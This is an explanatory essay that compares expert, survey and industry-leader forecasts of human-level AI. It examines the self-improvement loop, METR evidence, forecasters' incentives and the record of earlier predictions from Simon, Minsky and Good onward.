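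After critics pointed this out, including one who writes as titotal, the institute corrected its report. An update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the new wording, which says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This corrected the description of the answers, but panelists had already answered a question with only three options. The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the ambiguity because more than half of the panel will either agree or not, so panelists could give that event an ordinary probability.

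### Groups with earlier dates

Some groups give dates close to those of the company leaders. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast for "HLMI" was 2030 in a 2025 survey run by the website AI Digest. Here HLMI stands for human-level machine intelligence, which means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Unlike ESPAI's HLMI, it doesn't include physical work or a price requirement, so it is close to the event Hassabis forecasts, also for 2030.

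We can't attribute the whole difference between the forecasts to wording, because the respondents differed too. ESPAI's organisers chose whom to invite, while anyone interested could take the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Digest result as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", named after the scenario in which AI takes over AI research. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to volunteer forecasts about it.

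Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also had central estimates in the 2030s in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. So did models that project trends in computing power. A date from the main Metaculus question can't be compared directly with LEAP's, because the Metaculus question's four tests don't require an AI to do any professional's whole job.

### How much of the gap wording explains

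The table gives each median after the corrections above.

| Group | Event | 50% date | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | Every task, better and cheaper | 2047 | 2040 or 2057, depending on the version |
| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | Every occupation, better and cheaper | 2116 | Respondents first named a job that would be hard to automate |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2057 or 2058 | The published 2050 is conditional |
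| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2054 or 2055 | The published 2047 is conditional |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 | Participants volunteered |

Wording could explain much of the gap between Hassabis and ESPAI. About seven of the 17 years between 2030 and 2047 come from mixing in the fixed-years version. Physical work and the price requirement could account for several more, though nobody can tell how many without asking the same researchers about mental work alone. However, HLMI only has to be feasible, which could be true before anyone builds it, so a date for an actual system would be later than 2047, widening the gap.

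Respondents answered the survey in October 2023, and their median forecast had moved by 13 years since the previous edition. Comparing the survey with a 2026 forecast therefore partly compares opinions from different years, as well as different groups of people.

LEAP's disagreement with Hassabis is harder to explain away, because its experts answered in spring 2026 and its standard of ability is lower than his. An AI with every mental ability of the best human minds could do office work better than most professionals. It would count as AGI for LEAP once a company sold it at no more than five times the cost of a worker and most panelists accepted that it qualified. If those steps took up to nine years, a generous allowance for software, Hassabis's even odds by the end of 2030 would imply at least even odds by the end of 2039. The experts' figure for 2039 is about 20%, which leaves a gap of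 about 30 percentage points that wording can't account for.

The gap with Amodei is even larger. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him in early 2025 predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. This is a looser event than his Nobel-level AI and close to LEAP's standard of beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks. The panel's median for a similar event is about thirty years later. The price limit, the commercial launch and the wait for agreement might explain a few of those years.

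The ESPAI results suggest that the groups may disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development enough to reach HLMI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents assessed an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument roughly even odds of being broadly correct, so surveyed researchers don't dismiss the self-improvement loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But they were asked to assume that HLMI already existed, whereas Amodei expects the loop to get AI to that level.

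## Find the assumptions, information and incentives behind the gap

People who give different dates for human-level AI usually share most of their beliefs about it. To find out where they disagree, write each argument as a list of premises and look for the ones to which they would give different odds. Amodei's argument for an early date, as he made it in the World Economic Forum transcript from Davos, comes down to four premises:

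1. AI will soon do most of the coding and research that goes into building AI.
2. This will make AI research as a whole much faster.
3. The resulting AI will also be better at other sciences and other mental work.
4. Nothing physical, such as a shortage of chips, will delay this by more than a few years.

Amodei stated the first two outright. He conceded that AI can't speed up chip manufacturing or training time in the same way, and he hardly discussed how an AI that is good at AI research would become good at everything else.

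Small doubts about each premise compound. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of 0.8⁴, or 41%. If she lowers only the premise about other sciences to 40%, the total drops to 20%. These totals are minimums, because AI could also reach Nobel level through ordinary human research.

### From writing code to doing research

Amodei's evidence in January was that some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. But an engineer who produces more code doesn't necessarily make more discoveries.

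METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure the difference. Its trial with early 2025 models found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. In its February progress report, METR (2026) describes new data suggesting that later models materially speed up developers. In a July analysis, METR (2026) cites two estimates of productivity gains based on staff's own assessments. One was about fourfold, from Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview, and the other was about twofold. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code its staff merged into its software. But only 4 of 18 people in an Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of work on the software around it.

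METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures. People are poor judges of their own productivity. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, wrongly believed that AI had sped them up.

Supporters of the early date can reply that AI research is unusually easy to automate, because much of it consists of changing a training method and seeing whether the resulting model makes fewer errors, which a computer can check without human judgment.

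### How the self-improvement loop works

The self-improvement loop repeats these steps:

1. Researchers give their current AI part of the work, such as writing code, designing experiments and analysing results.
2. With that help, the same team tests more ideas each month.
3. Some of the ideas make training more efficient, so the same chips can produce a more capable model.
4. The company trains the new model and checks it.
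5. The new model takes over more of the work.

The loop is "closed" when none of these steps needs a person, but it can speed up research long before then. In May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that he was seeing "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making engineers much more productive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom Google appointed to lead DeepMind in August, went further in November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

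How much the loop speeds up research depends on the steps that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a ten-week research project has four weeks of coding, four weeks of waiting for experiments to run on chips, and two weeks of human decisions and review.

| What AI changes | Coding | Experiments | Human review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | None |
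| Coding is ten times faster | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 times |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| Coding is ten times faster and half the experiments are unnecessary | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.3 times |
| The same, and review is ten times faster | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 times |

Even instant coding doesn't double a laboratory's rate of progress, so an AI that writes all of the laboratory's code might speed up its work much less than outsiders expect. Once coding is fast, the next big gain comes from choosing better experiments, a skill researchers call "research taste".

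Companies may also keep the human review on purpose. If it takes two weeks and everything else is instant, the project can go at most five times faster. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", so Anthropic may choose to run the loop more slowly than it could. Kavukcuoglu also says that Google will not remove human oversight completely, according to *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026).

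Limited computing power is harder to dismiss as an obstacle. In April, Hassabis named it as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻. One reply is that researchers can test many ideas on small models, and that AI can find ways to get more out of the chips a company already has. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers still have to run expensive tests on large models.

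### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

A faster pace of research might not last, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Better AI does more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. If any step in this loop is weak, the whole loop is weaker. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing power.

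A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let C be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

S is proportional to Cʳ

so that each doubling of past effort doubles the efficiency r times. Suppose also that AI does the research, so the effort per month is proportional to S. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the one before. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

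With r at 1.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next two take about 9.5 and 7.6 months. With r at 0.7, they take about 16 and 22 months. Two researchers who see the same first year but assume different values of r could therefore make very different forecasts for the next decade. The formula also can't hold forever. With r at 1.5, it implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years, so the fixed supply of chips or some other limit would have to slow the doublings.

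The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses a more detailed version of this loop to forecast dates. It uses "effective compute", which counts better software as extra chips. A company that doubles its training efficiency with the same chips has doubled its effective compute.

The modellers first extend the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model then combines coding labour with computing power for experiments, using a formula in which extra coders help less and less when chips are scarce. It multiplies the result by research taste, which improves as the AI does. The total research effort makes software more efficient, though each further gain is harder to find, and the more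 efficient software raises effective compute again.

Many of the numbers in the model are unknown, so the group runs it many times with different guesses and gets a range of dates. A reader who disagrees with the dates can look for the guesses that led to them, but can't do that with a remark made on stage.

### How fast AI has been improving

Time horizons are the best-known evidence of faster progress. METR originally found that they doubled every seven months, which is roughly threefold growth a year. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, they doubled about every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on, or roughly tenfold a year.

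This difference has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose AI can complete 16-hour tasks and an Automated Coder must complete tasks of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Task length would have to double seven times, which would take just over four years at the old rate and two years at the new one. If an Automated Coder had to complete tasks of ten working years, that would add almost two years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

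The time-horizon trend supports the premise that AI will soon do most coding and AI research. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are weak evidence about chemistry or novel-writing. The faster trend also might not last. The essay includes a scenario in which doublings slow to seven months again by the end of 2026. Companies could quickly expand reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, while it was a small part of their spending, but multiplying it becomes harder once it is a large part.

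Newer evidence comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year over the following nine months, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

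If AI caused this acceleration, that strongly supports the premise that AI speeds up AI research as a whole. But *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. It suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems in about March 2026. OpenAI could then apply two years of human research at once, and afterward use computing power it had been unable to use well. Both explanations fit the data so far, but they imply different results for 2027, because a backlog runs out and a self-improvement loop should keep going.

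According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of AI capability stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and code. A lower loss therefore doesn't translate directly into more useful research.

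Researchers also disagree about what caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. Davidson writes that a November 2026 METR report about the company, taken at face value, shows AI speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but has only moderately changed his view of whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup. Anthropic's could have come from the same one-off gain from training models to reason. If so, it is poor evidence for the loop in which coding agents speed up AI development.

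Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but "probably not enough to cause a large acceleration". An apparent acceleration can also depend on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI guards against this by repeating its test on different selections, such as only record-setting models or only each company's main releases.

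Kaplan's article from December 2026 bears on the premise about physical limits. He writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at something when they came out. If progress doesn't require ever-larger training runs, a shortage of chips should delay it less. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since people need chips to find better algorithms. A shortage could therefore still slow progress by limiting experiments.

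| Evidence | Premise it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double every 3.5 months | AI will soon do most coding and AI research | The tasks are mostly software |
| Staff report two to four times the productivity | AI speeds up AI research | People misjudge their own productivity |
| OpenAI's loss falls seven times faster | AI speeds up AI research | A backlog of human work could explain it |
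| Algorithms account for most recent gains | Physical limits won't cause a long delay | Testing algorithms takes chips |

None of this is direct evidence that progress in AI research will carry over to the other sciences, where Hassabis had his main doubts.

### Hassabis's case for a later date

At Davos, Hassabis argued that code and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers. Developers can run tests on programs and use millions of the results to train the next model. It may take an experiment to find out whether a new chemical compound works or a prediction in physics is right. If a code test takes a minute and an experiment takes a week, an AI can learn from about 10,000 code tests in the time one experiment takes.

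Hassabis's own work is the best reply to this. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, replaced years of laboratory work with a calculation that takes seconds. He argues in Hassabis and Manyika that natural systems with a stable structure probably have patterns that a neural network can learn. But AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures, which had taken scientists about 50 years to collect, according to his Stanford talk in McDowell (2026). AI could move as quickly in other fields only if someone had already collected the data, or if it could learn from far less data.

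Slow experiments are also a bigger obstacle to making discoveries than to building Nobel-level AI. Human laureates have to wait for experiments too, and an AI could match their judgment while waiting just as long. Slow experiments are therefore a reason to doubt Amodei's date only if AI needs the results of many new experiments to acquire that judgment.

Hassabis also argues that posing a good question is much harder than answering one. When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, as it did several times in 2026, it is usually answering a question that a person thought worth asking. No automatic test can show whether a new question is worth years of work, so it is harder to train AI to pose good questions than to answer them. One reply is that AI could propose thousands of questions, work on each briefly, and learn which kinds lead somewhere. This is most plausible in mathematics,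 where trying a question takes few resources.

The "missing ingredients" that Hassabis mentioned in January may include continual learning, which he told Kantrowitz nobody had "cracked". In a separate Davos talk that Kahn reports, he also listed learning from a few examples, better long-term memory and better reasoning. Supporters of the early date can reply that AI will help researchers find the missing ingredients, or that enough memory and computing power will make some of them unnecessary. But if an ingredient requires a new idea, nobody can tell from a trend line when someone will have that idea.

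At Davos, Hassabis raised the possibility that closing the loop might require AGI in some fields. If so, Amodei has the order wrong, because people would need human-level AI before they could close the loop. A partly closed loop could still bring human-level AI sooner, so the disagreement depends heavily on the size of the "soft" speed-up.

### Why Hassabis moved his date

Hassabis changed his mind in May partly because of growing confidence in the industry's technical path. In McDowell's transcript, he also says that AI agents had become "genuinely useful" that year and that several things he had thought were further off had come together. (The university published the talk in June, but he gave it the same week as Google's May conference.) He still saw "a lot more work" ahead, but he now said that the leading labs could see what else they needed to do, a more confident claim than saying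 that ingredients may be missing.

His reasons for shortening the forecast again in October are less clear. Kanchwala reports the new range without an explanation. 澎湃新闻 attributes the change partly to his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, but doesn't quote him saying so. Isomorphic claimed in February that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins. That is good evidence that AI can speed up one part of biology, but it would be a weak reason to expect an AI with every human mental ability.

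Kavukcuoglu's November remarks suggest another explanation. In January, Hassabis said it was unclear whether AI could complete the self-improvement loop without a person. If he saw the loop working well inside Google during the year, he had good reason to move his forecast towards Amodei's date. This is a guess, and asking him which of his January doubts he has dropped would test it.

### Why others expect a longer road

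Yann LeCun rejects the assumption, shared by Amodei and Hassabis, that today's systems are close to the right starting point. In Kahn's account, LeCun argues that large language models succeeded because "language is easy" compared with the physical world. They can pass the bar exam, but we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He thinks an AI can't plan without a "world model" that predicts the consequences of its actions. If he is right, a self-improvement loop that makes language models more efficient might only bring the industry to the limits of that approach sooner.

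Hassabis partly replies to this in McDowell's transcript. He was surprised by how much language models learned without acting in the world, and suspects that language contains more information about the world than linguists had thought. People who rate a model's answers during training also pass on some of their own experience. The leading systems also learn from more than text, so LeCun's claim may not apply to whatever reaches human level. An AI that is good at research might even invent the world models LeCun wants. LeCun's examples are more persuasive against the version of Hassabis's event that includes robots than against AI that works only through a computer.

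In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades because new capabilities take time to be adopted. The delay depends on how fast organisations can change their rules, training and habits and, in high-stakes work such as medicine, on proof that a product is safe.

That delay doesn't count against Amodei's date. But they also argue that AI has to learn some skills from real use, which is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to expand carefully from one set of streets to the next. Their argument is an objection to the premise that gains carry over to other work.

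The moderator at Davos asked whether AI might be a normal technology, and Hassabis said he definitely didn't think so. The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the self-improvement loop runs inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools as soon as the tools work, so it doesn't depend on hospitals or banks adopting AI. This reply is strong for coding and AI research but weak for skills that a company can't practise in its own offices.

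### Inside information

The heads of AI companies know things that would improve anyone's forecast. Outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's loss curve until November 2026. Until December, outsiders also typically overestimated how much computing power it took to train Claude models, according to Kaplan, so anyone who used those estimates to predict Anthropic's progress started from the wrong numbers.

This advantage is greatest for near-term forecasts. A leader who has used an unreleased model knows something about what the public will be using in six months, but much less about whether researchers will find a missing idea by 2030. Leaders also know their own laboratories best, and may mistake a good year there for a trend across the field.

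A forecaster's access to information inside a lab can also change. Kavukcuoglu was already leading DeepMind when Hassabis gave his October forecast. Anyone who gives that forecast extra weight on the grounds that Hassabis runs the lab should check what he still had access to at the time.

### Incentives

Amodei has obvious reasons to make AI sound powerful and imminent. Investors will pay more for a company if they believe it is about to build Nobel-level AI, and Anthropic was raising money when he said at Davos that its revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. But a famous forecast that fails would embarrass him, and his warnings about danger invite regulation that could cost Anthropic money.

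In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis says that some of his peers are "way too certain" and suggests that raising money may be a motive for some of their messaging. He has incentives too. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, the same month he spoke of the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms partly to get governments and economists to prepare. Getting them to prepare may be a good cause, but a speaker who wants to create urgency has a reason to emphasise early dates.

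Sceptics have incentives too. LeCun's company will attract investors and staff more easily if they believe language models are a dead end. Academics can lose standing by repeating what looks like corporate hype, but seldom by being cautious. Some have spent decades on methods that language models have overtaken, and many can't afford the computing power to work on the largest systems. Writers known for predicting rapid progress, or for disputing it, have readers who expect more of the same.

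An incentive affects how much you can learn from a forecast, though it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Suppose a leader would say "soon" 90% of the time if human-level AI were close and 30% of the time if it weren't. If you started at even odds, hearing "soon" should triple them, raising your probability to 75%. But if the need to raise money would make him say "soon" 60% of the time even when AI wasn't close, hearing it should multiply your odds by only 1.5, raising your probability to 60%. If he would say "soon" equally often in both cases, hearing it shouldn't change your odds.

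### Signs that a forecast is distorted

It is better to look for evidence of distortion than to guess at motives. These signs apply to optimists and sceptics alike:

- **Different odds for different audiences.** The forecaster gives investors one probability and regulators another in the same month.
- **Plans that don't match.** A company that expects Nobel-level AI in two years makes hiring plans and signs contracts that would make sense only if it were 15 years away.
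- **Dates that follow money.** The forecast moves earlier before each funding round and later after it.
- **A date that never gets closer.** AI is always "two years away", and the forecaster doesn't explain the delay.
- **No possible disappointment.** The forecaster can't name a result that would change his mind.
- **A moving standard.** A sceptic names a task that AI can't do, and when AI does it, calls the task unimportant and names another.

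So far there is only weak evidence that Amodei's forecast dates shift with Anthropic's fundraising. His calendar dates hardly moved between October 2024 and January 2026, even though Anthropic raised money more than once in that period. He gave no date in his reported remarks when the company went public, which is when a bold one might have been most valuable. Securities law may explain that omission, since a company can face lawsuits over what it promises investors.

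Hassabis moved his forecasts to earlier dates in the same month as Isomorphic's funding round, but he changed them again in October, when there was no funding round. Two changes are too few to show a pattern. Comparing his public forecasts with what he told Google's board in the same months would be much better evidence.

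## Check how earlier predictions of human-level AI turned out

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date in the twentieth century passed without it. Sceptics cite this history as a reason to discount forecasts by Amodei and Hassabis, whatever the two men's motives or arguments. How much to discount them depends on what the early forecasters claimed, which was often milder than the versions people now repeat.

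### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the prediction to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. But Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980. No machine in 2026 can do every kind of manual work, so Simon's prediction, read literally, was at least 46 years too early.

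The rest of the passage makes the literal reading doubtful. Simon was describing what would be technologically possible, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he defended the book and forecast average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. That growth of about 3.5% a year is hard to reconcile with a belief that machines would soon replace every worker. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay hold up remarkably well.

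Simon's chess forecast is a fairer example of failure because anyone can check it. In 1957 he said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after his forecast.

Marvin Minsky of MIT is famous for a forecast he may never have made. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quotes him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied saying it. Darrach is an unreliable witness. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described watching the robot at work, though Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also reported that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years", but the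 same doubts apply to that quotation.

Minsky's own writing is more reliable evidence than the *Life* quotation. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction was due between 1992 and 1997. It was also wrong, but by about 30 years so far rather than almost 50.

The mathematician I. J. Good published several forecasts, so we can see how his predictions changed over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be working on the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

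### The 1972 poll

Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In 1973 Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

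The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half of the respondents were wrong, although the largest group was right. The median answer lies between 1992 and 2022, and linear interpolation gives about 2014. The typical respondent therefore predicted a wait of about 42 years, which was too short by at least 12 years. Simon predicted 20 years, which was too short by at least 46.

### What the collections of predictions show

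*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looks beyond famous examples to a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found them by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave dates for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer in a poll. A poll of 67 people therefore counts the same as one enthusiast's prediction.

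Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 predictions from non-experts (39%), and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting human-level AI. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

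The claim that human-level AI is always about 20 years away comes from this cluster. It contains 34% of the expert predictions, noticeably more than the 20% that would fall in any ten-year window if people had chosen dates evenly across the next 50 years. But about two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the window, and Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because they misread a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those who work directly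 on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years now looks strong among people who work on general intelligence and much weaker among other AI researchers, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse.

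Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepts the correction but maintains that experts are poor at predicting AI, because they still contradict one another, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists find that expertise seldom develops without feedback. This defence is reasonable, since at least one of two forecasts 50 years apart must be wrong.

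AI Impacts (2015) reanalysed an edited version of the same collection. It used the earliest year by which each speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and got a median of 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method. The year of a prediction was almost unrelated to how far ahead it placed human-level AI (a correlation of 0.13). That fits the idea that the predicted date always recedes, but people made most of the predictions within 20 years of one another, so the test is weak. The six earliest predictions were unusually optimistic. All gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

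Like the AI Digest survey, the collection may over-represent optimists, because most of the forecasters volunteered their dates. AI Impacts compared it with surveys of similar people and found that the survey medians were about a decade later.

Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from patterns in the dates, because the sample is so uneven. In a version of the collection with 65 forecasts, 46 came from three groups: five early AI scientists, 18 futurists who were in close contact in the 1990s, and 23 people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992. This is evidence against the common story that every AI boom has brought promises of human-level AI, since the 1980s boom was mainly about narrow commercial software. Armstrong and Sotala, by contrast, see strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" of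 any such forecast.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in depth, instead of tallying predicted dates, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the AI of the 1960s. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus had been largely right, for roughly the right reasons. So at least one forecaster of that period did well, by criticising the field's methods instead of predicting a year.

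### Forecasts that are still open

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of four groups, in which 170 of the 549 people invited responded. The poll asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower standard than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The paper summarises the 50% date as 2040 to 2050 because the groups differed. The median was 2040 for people at conferences on general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the responses, and 2050 for the most-cited AI researchers.

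They also report an earlier poll, which asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on general intelligence about something close to Amodei's event. The median date was 2045 for Nobel-level research and 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, meant for nine-year-olds. Language models were passing the bar exam by 2023, so the third-grade date was at least seven years too late.

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges won't be able to tell it from a person in conversation. (Turing himself expected a 30% pass rate by 2000.) Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has for more than a decade given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. A miss would count less against Legg's forecast than against Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil made his with much more confidence.

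### What the failures can tell us

A run of failed predictions doesn't show that the next one will fail, because any collection of dated predictions about something that hasn't happened will contain only failures and open cases. In 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew, a collection of predictions about powered flight would have looked the same. The failures still count against the forecasters, because a well-calibrated person who says "I am convinced", as Minsky did in 1967, should seldom be wrong.

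People also remember bold predictions that failed better than cautious ones that failed. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 100 of the 123 people who answered said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, those answers will have been wrong by at least 26 years. Most experts have already been too cautious about language models, which improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than they expected, as the blog Planned Obsolescence describes.

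Few of the failures were independent. The early optimists knew one another and shared an assumption. Some thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. When that proved false, their forecasts failed together. After n failures and no successes, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives the next attempt a 1 / (n + 2) chance of success. By that rule, the next prediction would have a 6% chance of coming true if the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were independent, but a 25% chance if they amount to only two independent failures.

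### Dates that recede and dates that come closer

New people keep making predictions, so human-level AI could always seem 20 years away even if no forecaster ever changed their date. For a single forecaster or repeated survey, the test measures how many years the predicted date moves for each year that passes. A value of +1 means the date moves one year later every year, so the wait never gets shorter. A value of 0 means the date has not changed, and a negative value means it has moved earlier. Where a forecast is a range, the table uses the midpoint.

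| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Years moved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1978 (made in 1962) | 1994 (made in 1970) | +2 |
| Kurzweil | 2029 (made in 1999) | 2029 (quoted in 2012) | 0 |
| Amodei | Start of 2027 (February 2025) | Mid-2027 (January 2026) | About +0.5 |
| Hassabis | End of 2030 (February 2025) | Spring 2029 (October 2026) | About −1 |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2061 (2016) | 2047 (2023) | −2 |

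Good's predicted date moved two years later for every year that passed. Amodei's shift covers only eleven months and could be due to rounding, but if he still says "one to two years" in 2027, he will be repeating Good's pattern. Hassabis and the surveyed researchers have moved their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, and they regard the agreement between methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. That agreement doesn't prove the dates are right, since everyone may be reacting to the same impressive products.

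### What has changed since the 1960s

Simon and Minsky had programs that played checkers and solved well-defined problems, but they had no long-run measurements to project from. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that simulated neural networks had at most a few thousand cells, while he estimated that the human brain had about ten billion. Forecasters today have years of data on computing power, model performance and investment, and they can try the systems themselves.

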